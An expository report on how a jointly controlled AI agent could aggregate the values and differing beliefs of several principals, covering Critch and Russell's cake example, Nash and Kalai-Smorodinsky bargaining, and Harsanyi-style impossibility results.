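# Choosing aggregation rules for jointly controlled AI: fixed weights, imposed common priors or bargaining

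## One AI agent, several principals who disagree about the facts

An AI agent observes its surroundings and acts on somebody's behalf. Most agents serve one person or organisation at a time. When several people, firms or states share an agent, they need an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that combines what each of them wants and believes into a single plan. Economists have studied such procedures since about 1950, mostly for governments, committees and negotiators.

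Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, applied the problem to AI. Their examples are office software controlled by a team, household robots run by a family, and a web security system shared by several companies or nations. They worry most that two states that cannot agree on how a joint system should behave may each rush to build their own and skimp on safety. The choice of rule therefore matters before any agent exists, because it affects whether the parties find sharing attractive enough to try.

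AI models already face smaller versions of this problem. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on tasks with several users, including an office scenario where a chief executive's order outranks an engineer's. Although the models could see everyone's rank, nearly all of them followed instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. The test is based on a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with externally specified weights. Yang and colleagues leave to later work the harder question of how to aggregate preferences when no ranking settles the matter. Their formula also has no separate term for each user's probabilities, so it doesn't cover disagreements about facts.

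### Terms

A *principal* is a person, firm or state on whose behalf the agent acts. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word only for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, not for people whose interests merely deserve care, such as the other side in a negotiation. Principals are numbered $j = 1, \dots, k$, and $U_j$ is principal $j$'s utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for that principal.

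A *policy*, $\pi$, is a full plan for what the agent does after every possible history of observations, including histories that may never occur. It gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, so an agent that decides by tossing a coin is still following a policy.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a principal holds when the agent is set up. Principal $j$ gives probability $P_j(s; \pi)$ to the course of events $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$.

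*Expected utility* is the average of a principal's utility over all courses of events, with that principal's own probabilities as the weights:

$$E_j[U_j; \pi] = \sum_s P_j(s; \pi)\, U_j(s)$$

The index $j$ stands on both the probabilities and the utilities. Each principal's wishes meet that same principal's beliefs, and nobody else's.

*Ex ante* means before the agent has observed or done anything, as in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018). Principal $j$ judges a policy $\pi$ ex ante by $E_j[U_j; \pi]$. After the agent has seen some history $h$, the principal uses $E_j[U_j \mid h; \pi]$ instead, and the two values can differ greatly.

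A policy $\pi$ is *ex ante Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal and no worse for the others when each principal judges by their own prior. In symbols, there is no $\pi'$ with $E_j[U_j; \pi'] \geq E_j[U_j; \pi]$ for every $j$ and a strict inequality for at least one.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

Critch and Russell illustrate this with two principals and a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see the cake and decide who eats it. It can give the whole cake to Alice, give the whole cake to Bob, or cut it in half. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, regardless of its colour. But they disagree about whether the cake is red or green. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each knows what the other wants and believes.

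Two policies illustrate the difficulty. Under the halving policy, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever colour it sees. Under the colour policy, it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green.

| Policy | Red cake: Alice, Bob | Green cake: Alice, Bob | Alice's expected utility, by her prior | Bob's expected utility, by his prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
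| Colour | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 | 27 |

Alice expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$ from the colour policy, and Bob also expects 27, by the same sum with the colours exchanged. Both prefer this policy to the halving policy, so the halving policy is not ex ante Pareto optimal.

They accept the gamble only because each is more than two-thirds sure of winning it. Each values half a cake at two thirds of a whole one, so both would choose a certain half over a fair coin toss for the whole cake, which has an expected utility of only 15. Their forecasts of 27 cannot both be right, because once the robot has seen the cake, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing.

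### Why beliefs are a separate problem from values

Suppose first that Alice and Bob both thought the colour was 90% likely to be red. The colour policy would then be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and Bob would refuse it. Their only remaining dispute would be about shares. Fixed weights are enough to settle disputes of that kind, by a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) still treats that theorem as the founding result of the field.

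Two firms that share a security system may both want as few break-ins as possible but disagree about where the next attack will come from. Because they have the same goal, they have good reason to compare evidence and nothing to bargain over.

When people disagree about both values and facts, they can agree on a policy *because* they disagree about the facts. The cake example is fairly mild, since one of the two at least ends up with a whole cake. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a worse case, in which two politicians vote on a reform. In one state of the world, the first politician gains 30 and the second loses 70; in the other, the payoffs are swapped. If each politician puts 80% on the state that suits them, each expects a gain of 10 and both vote in favour. But in either state, one of them loses 70 while the other gains only 30. Economists call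 agreement *spurious unanimity* when it exists only because disagreements in values and in beliefs cancel out.

A group might want to act like a single expected-utility maximiser and also to respect every unanimous preference of its members. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reports from earlier work that when members' beliefs differ, these two demands lead to dictatorship, in which one member's preferences settle everything.

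In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch says that a shared system should leave people's preferences as they are, but that the principals can exchange information and change their beliefs. One objection is that Alice and Bob could then talk until they agree, and Filan puts a version of it to Critch, citing a theorem of Robert Aumann's. Roughly, two people who start from the same prior cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

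Critch replies that real people do not start from the same prior. They differ in genes and culture, and they form much of their outlook before they have met many people unlike themselves. He also doubts that real disputes ever reach common knowledge. Two people who argue about whether a loss of privacy will cause distress may finish without agreeing on what counts as distress.

The reply seems right about people, but its second half also weakens the cake example. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's priors and, having heard each other out, no longer wish to change their own. They call this assumption critical. If Alice suspected that Bob had peeked into the kitchen, his 90% on green would be evidence for her, and she ought to move towards it before signing anything. So the example fits disagreements that remain after an honest exchange of evidence.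 In many actual disagreements, the parties have not had that exchange, and the easiest remedy is to hold it first.

### The candidate rules

Five rules could turn the principals' wishes and beliefs into one policy.

- With *frozen weights*, each principal has a share of priority that never changes, whoever predicts well, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities.
- With *shifting weights*, the agent multiplies each principal's share by the probability their prior gave to what the agent has observed, which is the pattern that Critch and Russell proved every ex ante Pareto optimal policy must follow.
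- With an *imposed common prior*, the agent uses one set of probabilities for everybody, whatever each principal believes, and only their values remain to be weighed.
- In *bargaining*, the principals measure gains from a fallback, which is what each gets if they agree on no joint agent, and choose either the policy with the largest product of gains (the Nash solution) or the efficient policy that gives each the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had (the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution).
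- A *belief-free dominance rule* ranks one policy above another only when the ranking does not depend on whose probabilities are right.

### Four tests for a rule

**Efficiency** can mean two things, and they give different results for the cake. In the first sense, a rule is efficient if no other policy would be better for one principal and no worse for the rest, each judging by their own prior. The colour policy meets this test, but the halving policy doesn't. In the second sense, everyone's expected utility must be calculated from one shared probability $p$ of a red cake. The colour policy then gives Alice $30p$ and Bob $30(1-p)$. Alice prefers it to a sure half only if $p$ is above two thirds, and Bob only if $p$ is below one third, so no shared probability makes both prefer it. At $p = 0.5$, it gives them 15 each, while halving gives them 20 each.

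Even at Alice's own probability of 90%, the colour policy is inefficient. It gives her an expected utility of 27 and Bob 3. A lottery that gives her the whole cake 70% of the time, and splits it equally otherwise, also gives her 27 but gives Bob 6.

Efficiency can be judged by each principal's own beliefs or by a shared set of probabilities, and there is an argument for each. Critch tells Filan that he cares about Pareto optimality mainly because it helps negotiations succeed. A plan that leaves out possible improvements may needlessly give one party less than its fallback, and that party then walks away. Each party makes that decision using its own beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) instead compares voting rules by a common set of beliefs, on the ground that unanimity built on contradictory beliefs has no moral force. A comparison of rules needs both measures, because efficiency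 under the principals' own beliefs bears on whether they will sign, and efficiency under shared probabilities bears on whether they are jointly wasting value.

The criterion is easy to meet on both readings. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake meets it, since any change would leave her worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, makes the same point about a policy that maximises only one player's utility, and adds that two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

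**Controllability** means that the principals can still direct or stop the agent once it is running, and that they can foresee who will influence it. A clear chain of command makes this much easier. Anthropic, for instance, has its AI, Claude, give the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on its models, then to users, though this order is not strict. It also wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop.

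Equal partners have no such hierarchy. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different owners, notes that when independent principals clash, nobody has automatic authority to decide. They need to reach agreement, follow a policy they settled in advance, or go to an arbiter they have both accepted. An aggregation rule is a policy of that kind, but it leaves open who may override it, for example whether Bob could switch the robot off as it carries the whole cake to Alice. Critch and Russell do not model what control the principals keep after launch, and they list it as future work.

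**Legitimacy** means that each principal could accept both the rule and its later results. Bob accepts the colour policy in advance, when he expects 27 from it. If the cake turns out red, he gets none of it, even though the robot has done what he agreed to. Critch and Russell's hopes for such contracts depend on the principals staying willing to uphold them after the implicit bets have been settled. Desai and colleagues likewise warn that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. In the interview with Filan, Critch goes further, calling the outcome unfair to people who came in with mistaken beliefs and declining to recommend the policy that his own theorem describes.

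**Resistance to misreporting** matters because the agent has to learn the principals' values and beliefs, and under bargaining their fallbacks too, largely from the principals. Critch gives the example of Alice overstating how well she would do without the agent, so that Bob gives her higher priority to keep her in the agreement. She might also misreport her beliefs. A rule is *strategyproof* if no principal gains by misreporting values or beliefs. Always halving the cake is trivially strategyproof because the robot never consults anybody. The colour policy depends on what Alice and Bob claim to believe, and the robot cannot check whether they really believe it.

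## Bargaining over the agent's policy, from 1950

Two principals who insist on efficiency must still settle how much each of them gets, which is most of their dispute. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked which of the efficient agreements two rational negotiators should expect to reach. His examples included trade between two nations and talks between an employer and a union. His method also applies to a shared agent because it uses only what each side stands to gain.

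### Nash's axioms

Nash assumed a heavily idealised negotiation in which both parties are highly rational and equally skilled, each knows exactly what the other wants, and neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. He represented the negotiation as a set of points on a graph. Each possible agreement is a point whose coordinates are the two parties' expected utilities, and one point marks the utilities they can expect if they don't agree.

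Each policy $\pi$ for a shared agent gives one point, $(E_A[U_A;\pi],\ E_B[U_B;\pi])$, where $A$ is Alice and $B$ is Bob. Nash's theory requires the set of these points to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The agent can reach the points in between by choosing randomly between two policies at the start and then following the chosen one throughout.

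Nash wrote down conditions that a solution ought to meet, instead of modelling offers and counter-offers. Kıbrıs (2008) states them as four axioms in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

- *Pareto optimality*: the agreement is efficient.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the two parties' names leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- *Scale invariance*: the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten leaves the agreement as it was.
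- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if the parties would settle on some agreement, and other options then drop out, they still settle on it.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four. Write $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the fallbacks. Among the policies that give each principal at least their fallback, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

$$\pi^{N} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \big(E_A[U_A;\pi]-d_A\big)\big(E_B[U_B;\pi]-d_B\big)$$

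The proof starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and choosing units so that the point with the largest product is $(1,1)$. No available point can then have coordinates summing to more than 2, because some point on the line between it and $(1,1)$ would have a product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side along the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If the whole square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require choosing $(1,1)$. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the choice is still $(1,1)$ when the unavailable parts of the square are removed.

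Nash's worked example has two people, Bill and Jack, who barter small goods. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The two men's utilities have no common scale, so the gap doesn't show that Bill did better.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky change

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has been the most controversial of the axioms. Nash defended it by arguing that two people who would call a bargain fair should also be willing to promise not to pursue certain other bargains, and so should reach the same one when those others are unavailable. But an option nobody takes can still show how much each side is giving up.

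The cake example shows how the Nash solution can leave Bob worse off when the robot learns to do something he values. Suppose for now that Alice and Bob agree about the colour, so they have nothing to bet on, and that both fallbacks are 0. The Nash solution is to halve the cake, with a product of $20 \times 20 = 400$. Now the robot learns to bake Bob a tart whenever Alice takes the whole cake, and Bob values the tart at 15. This new option is worth 30 to Alice and 15 to Bob. Its product is 450, so it becomes the Nash solution, and Bob's payoff drops from 20 to 15.

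Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which again single out one solution. They kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and put monotonicity in place of independence. As Kıbrıs states it, when the set of possible agreements grows and the other party's best possible result stays the same, you must not end up worse off. Let $b_j$ be the most that principal $j$ could get from any policy that leaves everybody at or above their fallback. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient policy for which

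$$\frac{E_A[U_A;\pi]-d_A}{b_A-d_A}=\frac{E_B[U_B;\pi]-d_B}{b_B-d_B}$$

On a graph, the solution is the point where the straight line from $(d_A,d_B)$ to $(b_A,b_B)$ leaves the set of available points. In the tart example, either principal could get as much as 30 before the robot learned to bake, and still can afterwards. Halving gives each principal two thirds of that and is still efficient, so the solution stays at $(20,20)$.

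The usual textbook comparison divides a pie between a risk-neutral person, whose utility equals their share $x$, and a risk-averse person, whose utility is the square root of their share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through this example with fallback utilities of 0. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two utilities, $x\sqrt{1-x}$, which is largest when $2(1-x)=x$. The risk-neutral person therefore gets two thirds of the pie, and the utilities are 0.667 and 0.577. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the highest utility they could have had. That is 1 for both, from getting the whole pie, so their utilities must be equal. Solving $x=\sqrt{1-x}$ gives each a utility of 0.618.

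The cautious person gets 33% of the pie under Nash and 38% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Two risk-neutral people would have split it evenly, so caution reduces a person's share under both rules, and Kıbrıs reports that this holds generally. A firm that fears losing everything should therefore expect less influence over a shared agent than a bolder partner with the same fallback.

Garrido-Merchán also mistakenly lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as not scale invariant. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of his fraction by ten, which leaves the fraction unchanged. So neither solution requires anyone to decide how many of Alice's units are worth one of Bob's.

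### The bargain over the cake

In the original example, Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour, and each judges a policy by their own prior. The results below are this report's own calculations from Critch and Russell's utilities and probabilities. The robot has three choices for a red cake and three for a green one, so it has nine policies without lotteries. Five of them are corners of the efficient frontier.

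| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Halve it | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Halve it | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Lotteries between neighbouring rows fill in the edges. The other four policies, including halving whatever the colour, lie inside the frontier.

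With fallbacks of 0, both solutions pick the colour policy, at $(27,27)$. The product of these two values is 729, compared with 522 at either neighbouring corner, and no lottery on the edges has a higher product. The policy also gives each principal 90% of their maximum of 30.

Suppose next that Alice could secure 15 without Bob, while Bob on his own would still get nothing. At $(27,27)$ her gain is 12 and his is 27. Moving along the edge in her favour takes 4.5 units from Bob for each unit she receives. One unit is a twelfth of her gain, but 4.5 units are a sixth of his, so the move would lower the product of their gains and the Nash solution stays at $(27,27)$. It moves only when Alice's fallback rises above 21, because her gain at $(27,27)$ is then less than 6 and one unit is more than a sixth of it.

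The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves straight away. Alice's best result is still 30, but Bob's falls from 30 to 29.17 because he can no longer count policies that leave Alice below 15. Each then gets about 83.8% of their largest possible gain, which puts the bargain at about $(27.6,\ 24.4)$. To carry it out, the robot follows the colour policy, except that it draws lots before looking at the cake and, with a probability of about 28%, commits to halving a green cake instead of giving it all to Bob.

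| Alice's fallback (Bob's is 0) | Nash: Alice, Bob | Kalai-Smorodinsky: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |
| 15 | 27, 27 | 27.6, 24.4 |
| 21 | 27, 27 | 28.1, 22.2 |
| 24 | 28.5, 20.3 | 28.4, 20.5 |

A variant that Kıbrıs mentions measures each party's best result over all policies, including those the other would refuse. With a fallback of 15 for Alice, it gives $(27.5,\ 24.9)$. The choice between the two definitions of "best" changes Bob's result by half a unit here, which matters if a contract leaves the term vague.

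The Nash solution in the table stays at $(27,27)$ when the fallbacks change because the frontier has a sharp corner there. On other frontiers, it can move with the fallbacks. When two risk-neutral people divide a pie, for example, any rise in one person's fallback moves the Nash split by half that amount.

Principals who expect to add safety restrictions later may prefer a rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because banning options they weren't going to use then leaves the agreed policy unchanged. For example, a regulator might ban the policy of giving Alice the whole cake whatever its colour, which nobody was going to choose. With fallbacks of 0, the Nash solution stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts to about $(26.3,\ 27.2)$ because Alice's best result falls to 29.

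### Where the fallbacks and the gains come from

For powerful AI systems, the fallback is hard to determine. If it is the race between separate systems that Critch fears, Nash's assumption that neither side can affect the other without consent fails, because what one state gets without an agreement depends on what the other builds. Each can then improve its bargaining position by making the other's fallback worse. In the cake example, under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Bob gains about 2.6 if he can reduce Alice's fallback from 15 to 0. A principal may also exaggerate their fallback or misstate their utilities.

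Another difficulty is that both solutions depend only on the utility pairs and the fallbacks. Kıbrıs calls this property welfarism, and critics of cooperative game theory have long disliked it. It is more troubling when priors differ, because the same utilities can come from certain gains or from conflicting forecasts. In the example, the utilities $(27,27)$ come from two forecasts that cannot both be right. The bargain could be the same if the cake were bigger and both principals were certain of a half worth 27 to them.

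Nash allowed for fair bargains in which two people agree to let chance decide who gains, so that only one of them benefits in the end. But both of his negotiators use the same odds. His theorem still applies when they use different odds, because the proof requires only a convex set of points. It is less clear that the result is still fair, because Critch's complaint to Filan on behalf of people with mistaken beliefs also applies here.

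### The weights a bargain implies

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is ex ante Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises $w_A E_A[U_A;\pi]+w_B E_B[U_B;\pi]$ for some non-negative weights that sum to 1. Principals who agree on such a policy through bargaining have therefore also set starting weights, even if they never discussed them.

For the Nash solution, the weights follow from the formula. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its logarithms. A small change in policy alters that sum by the change in Alice's expected utility divided by her gain, plus the same fraction for Bob. At the maximum, no available change can make the total positive, so the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum in which each weight is proportional to one over that principal's gain:

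$$w_A=\frac{1/g_A}{1/g_A+1/g_B},\qquad g_j=E_j[U_j;\pi^N]-d_j$$

With fallbacks of 0, Alice and Bob each get a weight of one half. If Alice's fallback is 15 instead, their gains are 12 and 27, and her weight rises to 0.69. The robot's policy doesn't change, since any weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the colour policy.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain at $(27.6,\ 24.4)$ lies partway along an edge, and only a weight of exactly 9/11 for Alice supports it. With that weight, every point on the edge has the same weighted sum, so a contract that recorded only the weights could give Bob anything from 18 to 27. To reach the bargain, the contract would also have to specify the lottery.

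Parties of very different strength may reject the symmetry axiom. Kıbrıs describes a weighted form of the Nash solution that drops this axiom and maximises $g_A^{\,p}\,g_B^{\,1-p}$, where $p$ is Alice's share of the bargaining power. In the cake example with fallbacks of 0, the agreement moves in her favour only if $p$ exceeds 9/11, or about 82%. The theory gives no way to measure $p$ for two firms or two states.

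All these weights apply at signing. To be ex ante efficient, the policy must then shift weight towards whoever better predicted what the agent observes.

### Bargaining before or after the news

Suppose Alice and Bob bargain only after the robot has told them that the cake is red. They no longer disagree about any facts. The corners of the frontier are now $(30,0)$, $(20,20)$ and $(0,30)$, and with fallbacks of 0 both solutions halve the cake. If they had bargained an hour earlier using the same rule, they would have agreed to a policy that gives Alice all of it.

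In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson named this dependence on the moment of choice the *timing effect*. It can appear even when the principals share a prior. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that red and green are equally likely. Without a deal, Alice will get half the cake if it is red and nothing if it is green, and Bob will get nothing either way.

If they bargain before seeing the cake, Alice's fallback is $0.5 \times 20 = 10$, and the Nash solution is to halve the cake, giving them 20 each. If they bargain afterwards and the cake is green, they still halve it. If it is red, her fallback is 20, and the Nash solution is a coin toss between giving her everything and halving, worth 25 to her and 10 to Bob. Averaged over the two colours, waiting gives Alice 22.5 and Bob 15. Alice therefore has a reason to delay the agreement and Bob has a reason to reach it early, even though neither knows anything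 the other doesn't.

With a shared prior, fixed weights avoid this problem. Maximising the average of a fixed weighted sum over the colours gives the same actions as maximising the sum for each colour separately. The Nash solution lacks this property because its implied weights depend on the principals' gains, which depend on when they negotiate. The principals of a long-lived agent therefore have reason to negotiate over the date of the bargaining itself, especially if one principal's alternatives are about to improve.

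### Optimism and delay

Axioms describe the outcome of bargaining but not the process. In the standard model of the process, two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which shrinks to a fraction $\delta$ of its size after each refusal. Garrido-Merchán shows that the first proposer offers just enough that the other gains nothing by refusing. The other accepts immediately, and the first proposer keeps $1/(1+\delta)$ of the pie, which is two thirds when $\delta=0.5$ and 50.25% when $\delta=0.99$. Kıbrıs reports that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

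That prompt agreement relies on both sides having the same expectations. In 2003 Muhamet Yildiz studied bargaining without a common prior, in which the parties disagree about who will get to make the offers. Suppose chance picks the proposer in each round, each party is 90% sure it will be picked, and the pie loses a tenth of its value per round. In the last round, the proposer takes everything. One round earlier, each party therefore thinks that waiting is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the current pie. They wait because no split can give them the 1.62 pies they want in total.

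Yildiz's main result is that the parties agree at once if they will stay optimistic for long enough. The right to make the next offer is then worth little, because the other side will still demand a large share when that offer is made. With the numbers above, the parties hold out until the final round if there are two to six rounds in all, and settle in the first round if there are seven or more. Optimism therefore causes delay mainly when a deadline is close, so a hard launch date for a shared agent could make delay worse.

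Field evidence is scarcer than theory. Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang fitted a model of bargaining with optimism to medical malpractice suits in Florida, in which a patient and a doctor may both expect to win in court. The model can estimate how optimistic the two sides were. But it assumes that excessive optimism is what prevents a settlement, so it is weak evidence that optimism, rather than something else, kept them from settling.

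Optimism about the fallback can prevent an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob will race for the cake if they cannot agree on a joint robot, and each is 90% sure of winning. By their own priors, the race is worth 27 to each. The colour policy is also worth 27 to each, and every other efficient policy is worse for one of them, so no agreement would benefit both. If each were only 80% sure, the race would be worth 24 to each, and both would gain 3 by agreeing. Critch warns that difficult negotiations make separate, competing systems more likely. Two states that each expect to win an AI race would face this difficulty before negotiations began.

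### Nash weights in language-model training

Developers already use the Nash product when they train language models, though for a different purpose. A model often has to improve on several objectives at once, and developers commonly combine them into one score with fixed or changing weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine ways of combining objectives, including Nash-MTL, which treats every training step as a bargain among the objectives.

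Each objective $i$ has a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. A step $v$ improves objective $i$ by roughly the inner product $g_i \cdot v$, and the fallback is to take no step. Nash-MTL looks for the step of limited length with the largest product of improvements. The answer is a weighted sum of the gradients:

$$v=\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i,\qquad \alpha_i \propto \frac{1}{g_i\cdot v}$$

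These are the same inverse-gain weights as in the cake bargain, except that the training program recomputes them as the gradients change. An objective that would gain little from the step gets a large weight.

Lu and Jiang tested the methods on mathematics problems, with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the objectives. On a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL and nearly all the other methods made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, Nash-MTL improved all three. Evidently, many steps that each look like a fair bargain don't guarantee a good result.

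The parties to this bargain are the objectives of accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They have no beliefs, and the program scores all of them on the same prompts and answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about principals who expect different things to happen.

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, come closer to bargaining between people. Their AI model proposes how to divide utility between negotiators, and a correction during generation pushes its proposals towards a larger Nash product and away from giving any party less than their fallback. All its proposals respected the fallbacks. It scored 99.45% for closeness to the Nash solution on synthetic problems, but 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations. The model takes each negotiator's fallback, resources and preferences as inputs, but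 has no separate input for their beliefs about the world.

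## Fixed weights and the imposed common prior, from 1955

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences are as consistent as a rational individual's and it goes along with its members whenever they all agree. Unlike a bargain over a shared agent, this result does not depend on what each principal could get without a deal.

### Harsanyi's theorem

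Harsanyi's members choose among lotteries, which give known probabilities to outcomes. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the group. One condition links them: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. It follows that the group's utility function has the form

$$U_0=\sum_j w_j\,U_j+b$$

for some fixed numbers $w_j$ and $b$. If the group must also share its members' unanimous preferences, no weight can be negative, as Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*.

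To see why, we can plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. Every member is indifferent between two lotteries at the same point, so the group must value them equally, and its valuation depends only on the point. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the group's. A valuation that averages in this way for all such mixtures must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

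The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and it applies only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each lottery. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call this assumption rather restrictive, because people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to get them. If the robot will give Alice the whole cake when the cake is red, Alice sees a 90% chance that she will get it and Bob sees a 10% chance, so there is no single lottery to which the theorem can apply.

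Under an imposed common prior, the robot uses one probability $p$ of a red cake for both principals, even if their own beliefs differ. It puts weight $w$ on Alice's utility and $1-w$ on Bob's. Whatever the colour, giving everything to Alice scores $30w$, halving the cake scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores $30(1-w)$. Halving wins whenever $w$ lies between one third and two thirds. The probability $p$ doesn't affect the choice, because neither principal cares about the colour for its own sake. With equal weights, the robot therefore halves the cake under any shared prior, and it needn't look at the cake first.

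By their own priors, Alice and Bob each expect 7 less from halving the cake than from the colour policy, and that loss could stop them from signing. If they would otherwise race for the cake, and each were 80% confident of winning, the race would be worth 24 to each. Both would then accept a robot that follows the colour policy and refuse one that halves the cake.

### Why no single prior respects every agreement

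Choosing a different $p$ wouldn't help. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that form the group's beliefs from the members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. They required that the group adopt any belief that everyone holds, and that its choices always be Pareto optimal. Only procedures that are dictatorial for beliefs satisfy these conditions, which means the group must adopt one member's probabilities.

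Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for a single given set of preferences, without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. Suppose two principals have different priors, and neither utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other. If the group maximises expected utility and shares every unanimous preference, then one principal's beliefs and values determine all the group's preferences, which makes that principal a dictator. A slightly stronger condition requires the group to side with one principal whenever the other is indifferent. This rules out even dictatorship, because the group would be indifferent whenever the dictator was, even if the other principal had a preference.

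The cake shows the reason. Harsanyi's coin-tossing argument still works if the coordinates of each point are expected utilities by the principals' own priors, so the group must still maximise a weighted sum. A policy that leads to outcome $x$ for a red cake and $y$ for a green one has the value

$$\big[0.9\,w_A U_A(x)+0.1\,w_B U_B(x)\big]+\big[0.1\,w_A U_A(y)+0.9\,w_B U_B(y)\big]$$

A group with one prior and one utility function must trade Alice's interests against Bob's at the same rate in both brackets. But the ratio of her weight to his is $9w_A/w_B$ for a red cake and $w_A/(9w_B)$ for a green one. The two ratios are equal only if one of the weights is zero. In general, the ratio in state $s$ is $w_AP_A(s)/\big(w_BP_B(s)\big)$. It is the same in every state only if the two priors are identical.

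One way to avoid the impossibility is to let the group's utilities depend on the colour, as though a red cake were worth more in Alice's hands. Mongin shows that this works, but the group then no longer has a definite prior. An observer could explain the robot's choices by many different probabilities, each paired with suitably rescaled utilities. When Mongin adds enough structure to recover the probabilities, dictatorship returns, at least over parts of the set of states.

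A group with more than two principals can give positive weight to several of them if they share a belief. Suppose seven of ten firms make the same forecast and the other three each make a different one. A group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity can give positive weights to the seven firms, but it must then give the other three zero weight. This follows from a result in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, which assumes that, for each principal, there are two outcomes between which only that principal has a preference.

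The same work extends the impossibility to principals with incomplete preferences, who cannot always rank two policies. Each considers many priors and finds some more plausible than others. A principal prefers one policy to another only if, under every prior, it is at least as good or falls short by no more than a set allowance, which is larger for less plausible priors. The group's most plausible priors must then be among the most plausible priors of everyone with a positive weight. If 61% is the single most plausible figure for Alice and 60% for Bob, one of them still gets zero weight, even if both find the neighbouring figures nearly as plausible. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, examined a broad class of preferences that depart from expected utility and also found aggregation impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

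These theorems prove that a conflict exists but don't show that it is large. If Alice and Bob were each less than two-thirds sure of their colour, halving would be efficient by their own priors too, so the imposed prior would cause them no loss even though their beliefs differed.

### Unanimity only where the odds are agreed

Gilboa and colleagues blame the requirement that the group respect every unanimous preference. In their example, two gentlemen agree to a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Their unanimity is spurious because they would not agree to fight if they had similar beliefs, and Gilboa and colleagues see no compelling reason for a group to endorse such unanimity. They claim only that the agreement to fight can't justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

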